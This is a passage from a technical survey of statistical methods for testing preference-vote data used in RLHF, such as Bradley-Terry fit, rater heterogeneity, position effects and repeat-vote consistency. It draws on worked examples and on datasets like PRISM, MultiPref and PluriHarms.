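Each test compared two menus that shared an answer S from one model and an answer T from an unrelated model. The third answer came from a relative of S's model in one menu and from another unrelated model of similar strength in the other. Under Luce's axiom, the third answer should not affect the odds of T over S. If related models take votes mainly from each other, those odds should be higher when the menu includes the relative's answer.

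Pooled over prompts, the log-odds rose by 0.10 on average, with a 95 percent interval from 0.05 to 0.16. An increase of this size would change odds of 1 to 1 into about 1.1 to 1, far less than the doubling in Debreu's example. The log-odds rose on average for all four judges.

The effect was weaker when the researchers compared menus within each prompt. The average rise was 0.03, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.09. Two judges, GPT-4.1 nano and DeepSeek V3.2, showed a clear rise of 0.12, and the other two did not. Related models also tended to win on the same prompts, so some of the pooled effect may come from shared strengths. This happens in the example of the two versions, where adding the old version raises the odds of the unrelated model over the new one from 0.81 to 0.96 even though Luce's axiom holds on every prompt.

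Evidence from people is more limited. In the PRISM dataset, 1,396 people rated two to four answers on one screen. Ratings of answers from two versions of a model had a correlation of 0.50, compared with 0.14 for unrelated models. But the change in choices that Debreu predicted was clear for only one pair, Claude 2.0 and 2.1.

### Pairs sampled from one model

Developers often collect RLHF votes on two answers from the same language model to the same prompt. Such answers may be even more alike than answers from two versions of a model. If so, for the same gap in quality, votes between them may be more decisive than votes between answers from different models. Bakshi and colleagues infer this from the Arena results and present it only as a hypothesis.

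Strengths that vary from prompt to prompt can distort Arena scores without distorting a reward model, which scores each answer to its own prompt. Only the part of the effect that occurs within a prompt would also affect a reward model, and the experiment with AI judges found mixed evidence for that part.

Bakshi and colleagues also looked for the effect in 177,467 human comparisons of summaries from OpenAI's summarization data, but they call the result inconclusive. Pairs from the same model had an estimated decisiveness of 1.17 (interval 1.08 to 1.24) relative to comparisons between a human summary and a model's. The estimate fell to 1.02 in the training data alone and 1.08 in the validation data alone, and both intervals included 1. Among summaries written by models, more similar pairs had less decisive votes, the opposite of the Arena pattern.

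If the effect exists, its consequences depend on the mix of pairs. Suppose every pair comes from one model and has the same decisiveness. Raising all the log-odds by 17 percent then stretches every score gap by 17 percent, and a developer can undo this by raising β, the strength of the penalty in RLHF, by the same proportion. The loop condition still holds, so a test of Bradley-Terry would not detect the effect.

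A dataset that mixes same-model and different-model pairs is harder to correct. With a decisiveness of 1.37, a score gap that gives a 60 percent preference between answers from different models would give 63.5 percent between answers from the same model. A reward model with one score per answer cannot fit both rates exactly, and changing β does not solve this.

Testing this would require two answers from one model and a third from another, all to the same prompt, with votes on each of the three pairs. If the first two answers differ by half a point of score and their decisiveness is 1.37, detecting the violation on one prompt would take about 2,700 votes per pair. With 50 votes per pair, a study would need at least 55 such prompts, and more in practice because the score gaps are unknown. Also asking voters to choose among all three answers at once would show whether the similar answers take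 votes from each other.

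## Differences between raters

Votes between related chatbots may look unusually decisive partly because voters have different tastes. Pooled votes from different people can also violate the Bradley-Terry model, even when each person's votes follow it.

Suppose half the raters follow a Bradley-Terry model with scores of 2, 0 and −2 for answers 1, 2 and 3. The other half vote at random, which is the same model with all three scores equal.

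| Choice | Raters with scores 2, 0, −2 | Random raters | Pooled votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 over 2 | 0.881 | 0.500 | 0.690 |
| 2 over 3 | 0.881 | 0.500 | 0.690 |
| 1 over 3 | 0.982 | 0.500 | 0.741 |

Bradley-Terry can fit pooled data poorly when raters differ. Suppose half the raters choose at random and the other half follow Bradley-Terry, with answer A scoring 2 log-odds units above B, and B scoring 2 above C. Across all raters, A is preferred to B with probability 0.690, and so is B to C. From these two probabilities, Bradley-Terry predicts that A is preferred to C with probability 0.833, but the true value is 0.741. It could not exceed 0.75 however large the score gap, because the random raters would still choose each answer half the time.

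Strong stochastic transitivity only requires the third probability to be at least 0.690, so a transitivity test would miss this misfit with any number of votes. A test of the loop condition can detect it because the log-odds sum to 0.55 instead of zero, but it would need about 370 votes per pair to do so 80 percent of the time. Even then, a rejection wouldn't show that raters differ. The pooled probabilities would be exactly the same if every rater had scores of 2, 0 and −2 but flipped a coin on half of all votes. Distinguishing these cases requires information about who cast each vote.

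### Comparing known groups

Some datasets record what kind of person cast each vote. MultiPref, for example, records whether each vote came from an expert or a crowdworker. The simplest test fits one set of Bradley-Terry scores to everyone, then a separate set to each group, and takes twice the difference between the log-likelihoods. With n answers and G groups, the statistic has (G − 1)(n − 1) degrees of freedom.

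In the example, suppose we know which raters belong to which half and have 25 votes per pair from each half. The statistic would be around 37, far above the threshold of 5.99 for two degrees of freedom. Without the labels, the loop test would detect a problem in the same 150 votes only about 18 percent of the time.

A rejection may mean that one group votes less carefully rather than that its tastes are different. To check, we can fit an intermediate model in which both groups share scores, but one group's scores are multiplied by a constant. In the example, this model fits perfectly with a constant of zero, so the groups do not have opposing tastes.

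The likelihood-ratio test assumes that Bradley-Terry holds within each group. Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2020), in *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions*, avoid this by comparing the two groups' choice probabilities directly. If each group casts k votes on a pair, and X votes in one group and Y in the other go to the first option, then

X(X − 1)/[k(k − 1)] + Y(Y − 1)/[k(k − 1)] − 2XY/k²

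estimates the squared difference between the groups' choice probabilities, and averages zero if they are the same. The test statistic adds up these estimates over all pairs, weighting each by k/2. To find out how large the total gets by chance, a program pools the votes on each pair, deals them back to the two groups at random, and repeats this many times.

The formula needs at least two votes per pair from each group, and Rastogi and colleagues prove that no test can work with fewer unless it assumes more about the votes. For example, one group might split evenly on every pair, while the other is unanimous on each pair but in an unpredictable direction. With only one vote per pair, both groups' votes look like coin flips, so a test can't distinguish them.

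Researchers used the test to check whether people who rate items one by one reveal the same preferences as people who compare them directly. The data came from six experiments on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk, with tasks such as judging the age of a person in a photo, the distance between two cities or the quality of an advertising tagline. Each experiment randomly assigned 100 workers to give either ratings or comparisons. The 2,017 direct comparisons differed significantly from the 1,671 derived from ratings (p = 0.003).

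That p-value may be too small, because workers supplied about six votes each on average and shuffling individual votes treats one person's votes as independent. For a survey in which people ranked types of sushi, the researchers avoided this problem by shuffling whole rankings, and found differences by sex, age and region. Still, the result on ratings is a reason for caution with datasets such as HelpSteer2, whose preferences come from ratings, because the same raters might have chosen differently if they had compared the answers directly.

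### When one answer means different things to different groups

Psychometricians check individual exam questions for differential item functioning, which occurs when students of equal ability from two groups have different chances of answering a question correctly. The equivalent for votes is an answer whose score differs between groups of raters while the other answers' scores match.

Suppose experts and crowdworkers agree about answers A, B and C, but experts score answer D a point lower. We can test this by giving D a separate score in each group, which adds one degree of freedom. This is more powerful than testing all the scores at once if we suspected D beforehand. But votes depend only on the differences between scores, so the votes would look the same if experts agreed about D and scored A, B and C a point higher. We therefore have to assume that some answers, called anchors, have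 the same score in both groups.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that RLHF needs this kind of analysis because raters may interpret the instructions differently. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable. Each rater could be consistent, so repeating the questions wouldn't expose the difference. If raters want different things, a developer might train models for different users, but if they understood the question differently, the developer should rewrite it. Differential item functioning alone doesn't show which is the case, so someone would have to ask the raters what they meant.

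### Looking for differences without group labels

The economists Daniel McFadden and Kenneth Train published a test in 2000 that needs no information about raters at all. It needs measured attributes of the options instead, such as an answer's length. The analyst first fits a logit model in which everyone gives the attribute x the same weight. For each option on a menu, the analyst then calculates

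z = ½ (x − x̄)²,

where x̄ is the menu's average of x, weighted by the fitted choice probabilities. Finally, the analyst adds z to the model as an extra attribute and tests whether its coefficient γ is zero. If tastes vary a little, γ roughly equals the variance of the weight on x across raters.

For a pair of answers, adding z changes the log-odds of the first over the second by γ(½ − p)(x(1) − x(2))², where p is the first model's fitted probability that the first answer is chosen. A positive γ therefore moves probabilities toward one half, most strongly when the answers' x values are far apart. In the opening example, let x be 1, 0 and −1 for the three answers. Half the raters then have a weight of 2 and half a weight of 0. The first model fits 0.652 for neighbouring answers and 0.779 for answers 1 and 3. Adding z with γ = 0.68 reproduces the pooled probabilities of 0.690 and 0.741.

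However, this uses the same discrepancy as the loop condition and needs just as many votes. It also can't distinguish varied tastes from coin flips by everyone, or from a choice curve flatter than the logistic one.

Another sign of differences between raters is overdispersion, which means that vote counts vary more than they would if votes were independent and had a common probability. Overdispersion appears when votes come in batches that share something, such as a country, a day or a rater. It does not appear if each vote on a pair comes from a different, randomly chosen rater, because the number of votes for an answer then follows a binomial distribution however much raters disagree.

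Suppose 20 people in each of five countries compare the same two answers, and the first answer gets 18, 16, 12, 10 and 9 votes. The average is 13, or 65 percent, so each count would have a variance of 20 × 0.65 × 0.35 = 4.55 if the votes were independent. The squared deviations from 13 add up to 60. Dividing by 4.55 gives a statistic of 13.2 on four degrees of freedom, with a p-value of 0.01. The variance of the counts is about 3.3 times what it would be if the countries had the same preferences.

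Overdispersion also undermines other tests of fit. If a rater casts m votes with a correlation of ρ between them, the variance of the total is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be if the votes were independent. The votes of a rater who slightly favours long answers might have a correlation of only 0.01, but over 1,000 comparisons of a long answer with a short one, this multiplies the variance by about 11. A test that treats those votes as independent can easily reject a correct model. One solution is to resample raters, with all their votes, when calculating p-values.

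### Checking one rater at a time

Georg Rasch's 1960 model of exams sets the log-odds of a correct answer equal to the student's ability minus the question's difficulty. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the student and the question as the two items compared, so we can adapt the usual checks of the Rasch model to votes.

Let p be the fitted probability of the answer the model favours, and let x be 1 if the rater picks that answer and 0 otherwise. Two statistics compare the rater's surprises with what the model predicts:

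outfit = average of (x − p)² / [p(1 − p)]

infit = Σ (x − p)² / Σ p(1 − p).

Both should be close to 1. Suppose a rater picks the favoured answer in four pairs but not in the fifth, which is the most lopsided.

| Probability of the favoured answer | Rater chose it | (x − p)² | p(1 − p) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | Yes | 0.160 | 0.240 | 0.67 |
| 0.70 | Yes | 0.090 | 0.210 | 0.43 |
| 0.80 | Yes | 0.040 | 0.160 | 0.25 |
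| 0.90 | Yes | 0.010 | 0.090 | 0.11 |
| 0.95 | No | 0.903 | 0.048 | 19.00 |

The outfit is 4.09, the average of the last column, and the infit is 1.61, the total of the third column divided by the total of the fourth. Outfit is higher because it gives much more weight to a single very surprising vote. If the rater had instead disagreed with the model on the closest pair, the outfit would be 0.47 and the infit 0.67. Values below 1 mean the votes are less random than the model predicts.

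A common rule of thumb accepts outfit values between 0.5 and 1.5, but five votes are too few to judge a rater. A rater whose choices follow the model exactly has a 5% chance of an outfit of at least 4.09, so about 50 of 1,000 such raters would have values that high.

Other person-fit statistics use the probability of the rater's whole set of votes. The best known, l(z), is the observed log-likelihood minus its expected value, divided by the log-likelihood's standard deviation. For this rater it is (−4.19 + 2.31)/1.16 ≈ −1.6, near the usual one-sided cut-off of −1.64. However, that cut-off relies on a normal approximation, which is poor with so few votes.

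None of these statistics distinguishes a careless rater from one with unusual tastes. Someone who chose at random on these five pairs would have an average outfit of 3.7 and infit of 2.3, and someone who sincerely preferred the unpopular answers would score even higher. Removing raters with poor fit could therefore remove a minority's opinions along with the mistakes, and the remaining votes would fit better whichever was removed.

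Researchers have applied some of these methods to votes on language-model answers. Bakshi and colleagues' correction for overdispersion on Chatbot Arena implies that the votes varied about 1.7 times as much as independent votes would. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend testing for differential item functioning, but their experiments on two RLHF datasets measure raters' consistency. Rasch statistics are established for exams and questionnaires, and McFadden and Train's test for consumer and travel choices. Rastogi and colleagues applied their test to data on crowdsourcing, football and sushi.

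### Evidence of systematic disagreement

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects votes but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity or the criterion the rater used. Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset is a useful test case because raters judged about half the pairs by which answer was more helpful and the other half by which was less harmful. The criterion isn't an input to a reward model trained on both halves.

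Their method gives each answer a mean score μ and a spread σ instead of a single score, and sets

p(i,j) = Φ((μ(i) − μ(j)) / √(σ(i)² + σ(j)²)).

They then calculate r², the variance of the means divided by the sum of that variance and the average σ². It was 0.89 for the helpfulness votes and 0.77 for the harmlessness votes, but only 0.53 when they combined the two. A second version of the method, which divides possible scores into categories, gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41, respectively.

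This is good evidence that mixing criteria detectably affects the votes. But r² has no rejection threshold, and ordinary noise lowers it too, because the method counts a rater's random errors as hidden context. The 0.53 is informative only in comparison with the values for each half separately, which can't be computed for an unlabelled dataset.

The estimated spread was still useful. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into doing harm, a standard reward model trained on both halves scored the harmful answer higher 25.1 percent of the time. Scoring each answer near the bottom of its estimated range cut this to 20.3 percent with the first version and 13.4 percent with the second, but lowered accuracy on helpfulness by about two percentage points.

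Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that, with hidden context, Bradley-Terry scores rank answers by their average win rate if every pair is equally common and each answer has its own score. This voting rule is called the Borda count. Suppose 60 percent of raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40 percent rank them B, C, A. A beats each rival with 60 percent of the vote, but B beats C unanimously, so B has the higher average win rate and gets the highest score. The fitted model predicts that only 42 percent of raters prefer A to B. *The Sign Estimator* similarly finds that standard training on pooled votes can give weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little.

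*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines why raters disagree. It counts a pair of answers as divergent if raters disagreed about which was better, unless all the votes were ties or slight preferences. In MultiPref, 39 percent of pairs met this definition, as did 24 percent in HelpSteer2.

These percentages alone don't show that tastes differ. If everyone had identical tastes and a 75 percent chance of choosing the better answer, four raters would still disagree on 68 percent of pairs. The researchers found better evidence by reading samples of divergent pairs and identifying the causes of disagreement, often more than one per pair.

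| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length or amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in style | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Refusing for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |

Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences rather than mistakes. That is plausible, but they inferred the causes from the answers rather than asking the raters. If two answers differ in length, raters who care about length may disagree, but so may raters who find the answers equally good and choose at random. The causes can also interact. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of disagreement in language data, notes that people from different groups may interpret the same ambiguous text in systematically different ways.

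### What anonymous votes cannot reveal

The pooled votes in the opening example have a third possible source. Three quarters of raters could have scores of 2, 0 and −2, and the other quarter scores of −2, 0 and 2. The table shows how often two votes comparing answers 1 and 2 would disagree in each case, assuming that a rater who votes twice doesn't remember the first vote.

| Raters | Two different raters disagree | One rater disagrees with themselves |
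|---|---|---|
| Half have scores 2, 0, −2; half vote at random | 42.7% | 35.5% |
| Three quarters have scores 2, 0, −2; one quarter have −2, 0, 2 | 42.7% | 21.0% |
| All have scores 2, 0, −2 but flip a coin half the time | 42.7% | 42.7% |

Repeated votes can separate these cases, which single votes can't. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that the gap between the two columns measures lasting disagreement. The gap is half the variance, across raters, of each rater's average vote, scored from −1 (always the second answer) to 1 (always the first). They also consider raters who have no preference but must pick an answer. An even split could come from such raters, from two opposed camps or from pure noise, and only an option to abstain reveals how common raters with no preference are. They checked these results on synthetic data, not on real raters.

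Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, prove a related result about recovering types of rater. Its conditions are specific:

- An answer's score is a weighted sum of known features, and the weights vary between raters.
- Each rater's votes follow Bradley-Terry with that rater's weights.
- Each rater casts one vote on one pair, and nothing else is known about the rater.

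Under these conditions, even votes from infinitely many raters don't determine how the weights are distributed. The proof uses a population in which half the raters have one set of weights and half have the opposite weights. Every pair then splits evenly, whatever the weights are. More generally, the votes depend on how far one type outnumbers its opposite, but not on how many raters belong to each. A population split 60 to 40 between opposite types produces the same votes as one in which 20 percent belong to the first type and 80 percent choose by coin flip.

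Despite this result, anonymous votes can contain evidence of differences between raters, as in the opening example, where the votes don't fit Bradley-Terry. The result also doesn't apply to datasets such as MultiPref and PRISM, which identify raters who voted many times. But a standard reward model ignores those identities, so the result still applies to a model trained on these datasets.

Asking each rater to choose the best of three answers can get around the problem. Chidambaram and colleagues use a 2012 theorem by Jeremy Fox and colleagues to show that one such choice per rater is enough if the features vary sufficiently, the answers shown don't depend on the rater's type, and extreme weights are rare enough. In the example, answer 2 would get 22.5 percent of choices among all three answers if half the raters choose at random, and 11.7 percent if a quarter have opposite tastes. About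 100 choices would usually be enough to distinguish these two populations. They would not distinguish a population in which half the raters always choose at random from one in which every rater does so half the time, because the latter falls outside the theorem's assumptions.

Chidambaram and colleagues tested the idea with three simulated personalities, two of them exact opposites. Each simulated user made one choice, and a program sorted users into types while training a language model for each type. When users chose among three phrases instead of two, accuracy rose from 51.5 to 58.4 percent for one of the opposites and from 55.0 to 58.4 percent for the other. It fell slightly for the third personality. Models trained with the true personality labels reached 76 and 77 percent for the opposites, so the program was still far from identifying types well, even though this is possible in theory.

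Another solution is to record which votes came from the same person. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that, without rater information, no method that minimizes an average loss over votes, as most practical training methods do, can reliably estimate how much score gaps vary between raters. Two votes by the same person, even on different prompts, are enough to avoid this problem because they show which preferences go together.

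### Mixtures of Bradley-Terry models

If votes come from several types of rater, we can try to estimate each type's scores. One way is the mixture model that Chawla and colleagues fitted to language models' choices:

p(i,j) = Σ π(k) [α(k)/2 + (1 − α(k)) / (1 + exp(−(s(i,k) − s(j,k))))], taken over all components k.

Here π(k) is the share of comparisons that use component k, α(k) is how often that component picks between the options uniformly at random, and s(i,k) is its score for option i. The researchers allowed up to five components and used a prior that favours fewer. On simulated data, the method recovered up to four components well but was less successful with five.

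To check that the extra components weren't just fitting noise, they divided the pairs into five groups and predicted the votes in each group from the votes in the other four. For most combinations of language model and task, the mixture predicted at least as well as ordinary Bradley-Terry and a single component with coin flips. The gains were largest for comparisons of isotopes' half-lives and for the Moral Machine, which asks whom a runaway car should hit. They were small or absent for city populations and jokes.

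However, the mixture doesn't explain all the misfit. It needed only one component for Gemma 4 31B on the Moral Machine and for OLMo 3 7B on half-lives. A single component always satisfies strong transitivity, with or without coin flips, but both models violated it significantly in the deficit test, by typical excesses of 0.033 and 0.077 respectively.

Chawla and colleagues also fitted the mixture to human votes from the original Moral Machine experiment and found three components. The largest, with 59 percent of comparisons, favors saving children and pregnant women and sacrificing executives and criminals. The second, with 26 percent, largely reverses this and favors saving doctors, executives and people who obey the crossing signal. The third, with 15 percent, has no clear interpretation.

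These are shares of comparisons, not of people. The model draws a component separately for each vote, regardless of who cast it, so one person's votes could come from all three. The held-out tests covered only language models, so they don't confirm the human components.

The near-reversal makes the human result harder to interpret. If the second component were the exact opposite of the first, the two together would produce the same votes as a single component that covers 85 percent of comparisons and chooses at random in 61 percent of them. The evidence for a second group therefore comes only from the ways its preferences differ from an exact reversal of the first group's.

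Correlated noise can mimic a mixture too, as Chawla and colleagues acknowledge. If raters' liking for detail follows a normal distribution, the scores of detailed answers rise and fall together from rater to rater. Thurstone's model with correlated noise gives exactly the same choice probabilities when one person's liking for detail varies in this way from vote to vote. The correlated noise that improved Ameli and colleagues' fit to Chatbot Arena could therefore reflect differences between voters, changes within voters or similarities between chatbots. Several votes from each person would help separate these explanations, because a lasting taste for detail would appear in all of that person's votes.

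## Whether the same rater gives the same answer twice

A rater who compares the same two answers twice may choose differently for three reasons. The rater may find the answers close and choose each with some probability, as a choice model allows. The rater may be reacting to something that should not matter, such as the order of the answers or the wording of the question. Or the rater may have no preference and vote only because the task requires it.

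A model with one fixed score per answer can fit all three kinds of vote. In each row of this table, raters choose answer A over B in 75 percent of votes when the order is random. The last two columns show how often two votes by the same rater would agree, assuming the rater doesn't remember the first.

| Raters | Agreement, same order | Agreement, order swapped |
|---|---|---|
| All choose A 75 percent of the time | 62.5% | 62.5% |
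| All choose A if it comes first, and flip a coin if it comes second | 75% | 50% |
| Half always choose A, and half have no preference and flip a coin | 75% | 75% |

Bradley-Terry fits the single votes perfectly in every row, with A scoring 1.10 above B. This gap is correct if each rater chooses A 75 percent of the time. If the order of the responses sways raters, the gap depends on how often A comes first, and it would be zero if A always came second. If half the raters have no preference, the gap doesn't match any individual rater's preference.

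Comparing more answers doesn't always expose the problem, because if a rater flips a coin on every pair, a model that gives all the answers equal scores still fits the votes. A developer might then conclude that the answers are equally good, although the votes don't measure their quality.

### Repeating the same comparison

If a rater chooses A with probability p each time, two independent votes agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². A rater with p = 0.75 gives the same answer twice 62.5 percent of the time, and one with p = 0.9 does so 82 percent of the time. Changed votes are evidence against a choice model only if their frequency differs from what the model predicts.

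Usually we know only q, the share of all raters' votes that went to A. If every rater has the same probability of choosing A, a rater's two votes should agree at a rate of q² + (1 − q)². Agreement is higher if raters have lasting differences, as in the last row of the table, or if they remember their first vote. It can't be lower if each rater's probability stays fixed, so a lower rate means that something changed between the two votes, such as the order of the answers. Distinguishing 62.5 percent agreement from 50 percent with 80 percent power takes about 120 repeated comparisons.

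*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports one of the few experiments that repeated votes on AI answers. Ten people returned after three days and compared the same answers again, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68 percent of 75 comparisons, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 57 to 79 percent. If raters had to pick one of two answers and chose their favourite 80 percent of the time on every pair, we would expect them to repeat their choice 68 percent of the time. The same rate could also arise if they always chose the same answer on some pairs and chose at random on others. This calculation is only approximate here because raters could also answer "about the same".

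Raters were less consistent when they voted "slightly better", so the researchers tested their models only on "much better" votes. The choice models above all predict that weak preferences change more often, so this inconsistency is not a sign of bad data.

In a larger experiment, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*) asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney. They repeated six comparisons twice in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks, and randomly switched the patients' positions. Their second study included 52 people, who gave their usual answer at least 99 percent of the time on three easy comparisons and 86 to 88 percent of the time on three controversial ones.

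One of the controversial comparisons split the votes 53 to 47. If everyone had chosen with those probabilities, two votes by the same person would have agreed about half the time. The stability figures imply that they agreed roughly 80 percent of the time. Most of the disagreement on this comparison was therefore between people with different lasting preferences, whereas a fixed-score model would imply that everyone saw the patients as almost equally deserving.

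The remaining changes look like close decisions. On that comparison, people took an average of 13.7 seconds when they departed from their usual answer and 9.1 seconds when they gave it. Careless clicking would probably have been faster. Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a Bradley-Terry model to each person's choices, using the patients' characteristics. On the controversial comparisons, people whose fitted scores for the two patients were further apart answered more consistently, as the model predicts.

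They also trained a separate prediction model on each session to see whether people changed how they decided. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80 percent of all possible comparisons, against 89 percent for a simulated person who always followed the same rule. But the simulated person never chose at random, so randomness in real people's choices could explain the difference even if nobody changed their criteria.

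Ghafouri and colleagues propose repeating 5 to 8 percent of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. In their example, 500 repeats add $250 to a $5,000 budget. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, but even 20 would leave a margin of error of about 21 percentage points around an agreement rate of 62.5 percent. With so few repeats per rater, we can identify only extreme cases, so repeats are more informative when we pool them across raters.

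### Swapping the positions

Suppose 200 raters compare A and B in both orders. Of these, 120 choose the same answer twice, 50 choose whichever answer comes first, and 30 choose whichever comes second. Without a position effect, a rater who chooses A with probability p has probability p(1 − p) of choosing whichever answer comes first both times, and the same probability of choosing whichever comes second both times, so the two kinds of switch should be equally common.

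McNemar's test compares them and ignores the raters who didn't switch:

(50 − 30)² / (50 + 30) = 5.0.

Without a position effect, this statistic approximately follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, so the p-value is 0.025. The agreement rate alone would not have revealed the problem, because these raters gave the same answer both times in 60 percent of cases, close to the 62.5 percent expected when p is 0.75.

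Half the raters should see A first in the first round and B first in the second, and the other half should see the reverse. If every rater saw A first in the first round and B first in the second, a general shift in preference from A to B would look like a preference for whichever option was shown first.

McNemar's test can miss position effects that work in opposite directions. If some raters favour the first answer and others the second, their switches cancel out. We can detect this by comparing how often raters switch when the order is reversed with how often they switch when it stays the same. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) reports both rates for an AI model that compared statements in replications of political science studies. When the researchers repeated 493 identical requests, the model chose the same winner 98.6 percent of the time. Reversing the order changed the winner in 8.8 percent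 of cases in one study and 8.5 percent in another. In the second study, the average bias towards either position was only 0.3 percentage points, so McNemar's test would have found little, even though order affected individual choices.

Researchers can also detect an average position effect without repeats, as long as the answers were shown in random order and the dataset records that order. With 10,000 independent votes and no position effect, the first answer should win 50 percent of the time, with a standard error of 0.5 points. A share of 52 percent would be strong evidence of an effect. Researchers can't run this check on datasets that store only a "chosen" and a "rejected" answer.

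*DIAL* (2026) notes that the Bradley-Terry model can include order effects, as Roger Davidson and Robert Beaver proposed in 1977. In the simplest version, the log-odds of i over j are s(i) − s(j) + γ when i comes first and s(i) − s(j) − γ when it comes second. Testing whether γ is zero checks for a position effect while allowing for differences in quality.

Pairs of identical answers can provide another check, since any consistent preference between them must come from position. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) used such pairs as attention checks when people rated how similar two answers were. Raters gave identical answers the maximum score in 46 of 48 cases. They also rated other pairs again after a delay, in reverse order, and every repeat rating was within one point of the original on a five-point scale. Judging similarity may be easier than choosing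 a favourite, so preference votes could be less stable.

### Changing the wording

In a wording test, raters answer the same question phrased in two ways, such as "Is this response helpful?" and "Does this response assist the user effectively?" Some votes will change by chance, so the share that change after rewording needs to be compared with the share that change on exact repeats. If raters give the same answer on 70 percent of 400 exact repeats and 60 percent of 400 reworded ones, the difference is about three standard errors, assuming independent votes. McNemar's test can then show whether the new wording moves votes towards one answer more than the other.

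The two wordings of a question must mean the same thing. Ghafouri and colleagues give "accurate" and "accurate and complete" as an invalid pair, because the second adds a criterion. Wording tests can't detect raters who consistently interpret a question differently from one another. Detecting those differences requires the tests of differential item functioning described earlier.

### Answers without a preference

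People often answer questions on which they have no opinion. The political scientist Philip Converse described this in 1964, after finding that people's answers to some political questions had little relation to their earlier answers. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. In 1995, the psychologist Paul Slovic argued that people also construct preferences while answering, from whatever considerations come to mind. A constructed preference can reflect what a rater values, but it may change when the question's wording draws attention to something else.

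Repeated votes alone can't distinguish a rater with no opinion (a non-attitude) from one who has read both answers carefully and finds them equally good, because either may agree with an earlier vote half the time. Separate options for "equally good" and "no opinion" would help. Researchers can also make one answer clearly better and ask again. A rater who found the original answers equally good should now prefer the improved one, while a rater who isn't judging quality may still choose at random.

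### Inconsistent ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such problems in two existing datasets of ratings. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had people score chatbot answers by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and recorded its position as a number from 1 to 100 that the raters didn't see. For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100.

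Ghafouri and colleagues used software to find similar items rated by the same person and called two ratings inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points. By this definition, 136 of 683 pairs of ratings in PRISM (19.9 percent) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7 percent) were inconsistent.

Many of these differences may be reasonable. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 also had identical answers, so some raters may have preferred one answer to a similar one. The result also depends on which pairs count as similar. With the same similarity threshold but a much larger pool of 43,933 pairs, 54.9 percent were inconsistent.

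In PluriHarms, nobody rated the same prompt twice. The 673 comparisons come from seven pairs of prompts. In four of those pairs, Ghafouri and colleagues judged that one prompt should be rated more harmful than the other. They considered the prompts within each of the other three pairs equivalent, but 16.7 percent of raters' scores for those pairs differed by more than 30 points.

| Topic of the equivalent prompts | Average ratings | Differences over 30 points |
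|---|---|---|
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |

The wording of the reactor prompts seems to have affected ratings, because the average shifted by 15 points between the two versions. One person rated them 100 and 0. Almost as many people gave the two app prompts very different ratings, but the averages were nearly the same. This could be random variation, or people could have reacted to the wording in opposite ways. Having people rate exactly the same prompt twice would distinguish these explanations.

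### The 44 exact repeats

In PRISM, 44 of the inconsistent pairs had the same prompt, answer and chatbot. Ghafouri and colleagues classified them by reading each case and judging whether someone could plausibly have a stable preference about it.

| Classification | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | A polite reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
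| Measurement artifact, such as a misread answer | 4 (9%) | A reply that only repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | A reply agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 |

These percentages don't show how common non-attitudes are in PRISM, because every case was selected for a difference of at least 15 points. Kirk and colleagues also found 44 cases, not selected for large differences, in which one person scored identical answers, usually from related chatbots. The median difference in those cases was 1 point and the mean was 5.8. When different people scored identical answers to the same prompt, the mean gap between the highest and lowest scores was 35.4 points.

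Some of the exact repeats may have been rated on the same occasion. After the first turn of a conversation, PRISM showed two answers from the same chatbot side by side. If those answers were identical, a rater who expected them to differ might have given them different scores. That difference would be weak evidence about whether the rater's preferences were stable over time.

The classification is also a matter of judgment, as Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge. They labelled all 18 inconsistencies on greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, and they present this as support for their categories. But a generic prompt was one of the signs they used to identify a non-attitude, so the pattern partly follows from their criteria.

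A change in a rating doesn't always change the vote either. The reply about Kanye West, which scored 87 and 54, would have beaten an answer that scored 40 both times. Against an answer that scored 70 both times, it would have won once and lost once.

### Removing inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues used another measure in PluriHarms to see whether inconsistency affects conclusions about harm. They grouped prompts into themes such as child harm and privacy, then divided the variation in each rater's scores within a theme by the variation in random groups of the same rater's scores. Raters with below-median inconsistency rated harm 13.2 points higher on average than the rest.

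This measure doesn't test whether a rater would repeat an answer. A rater who carefully distinguishes mild from severe prompts within a theme can appear less consistent than one who scores them all similarly.

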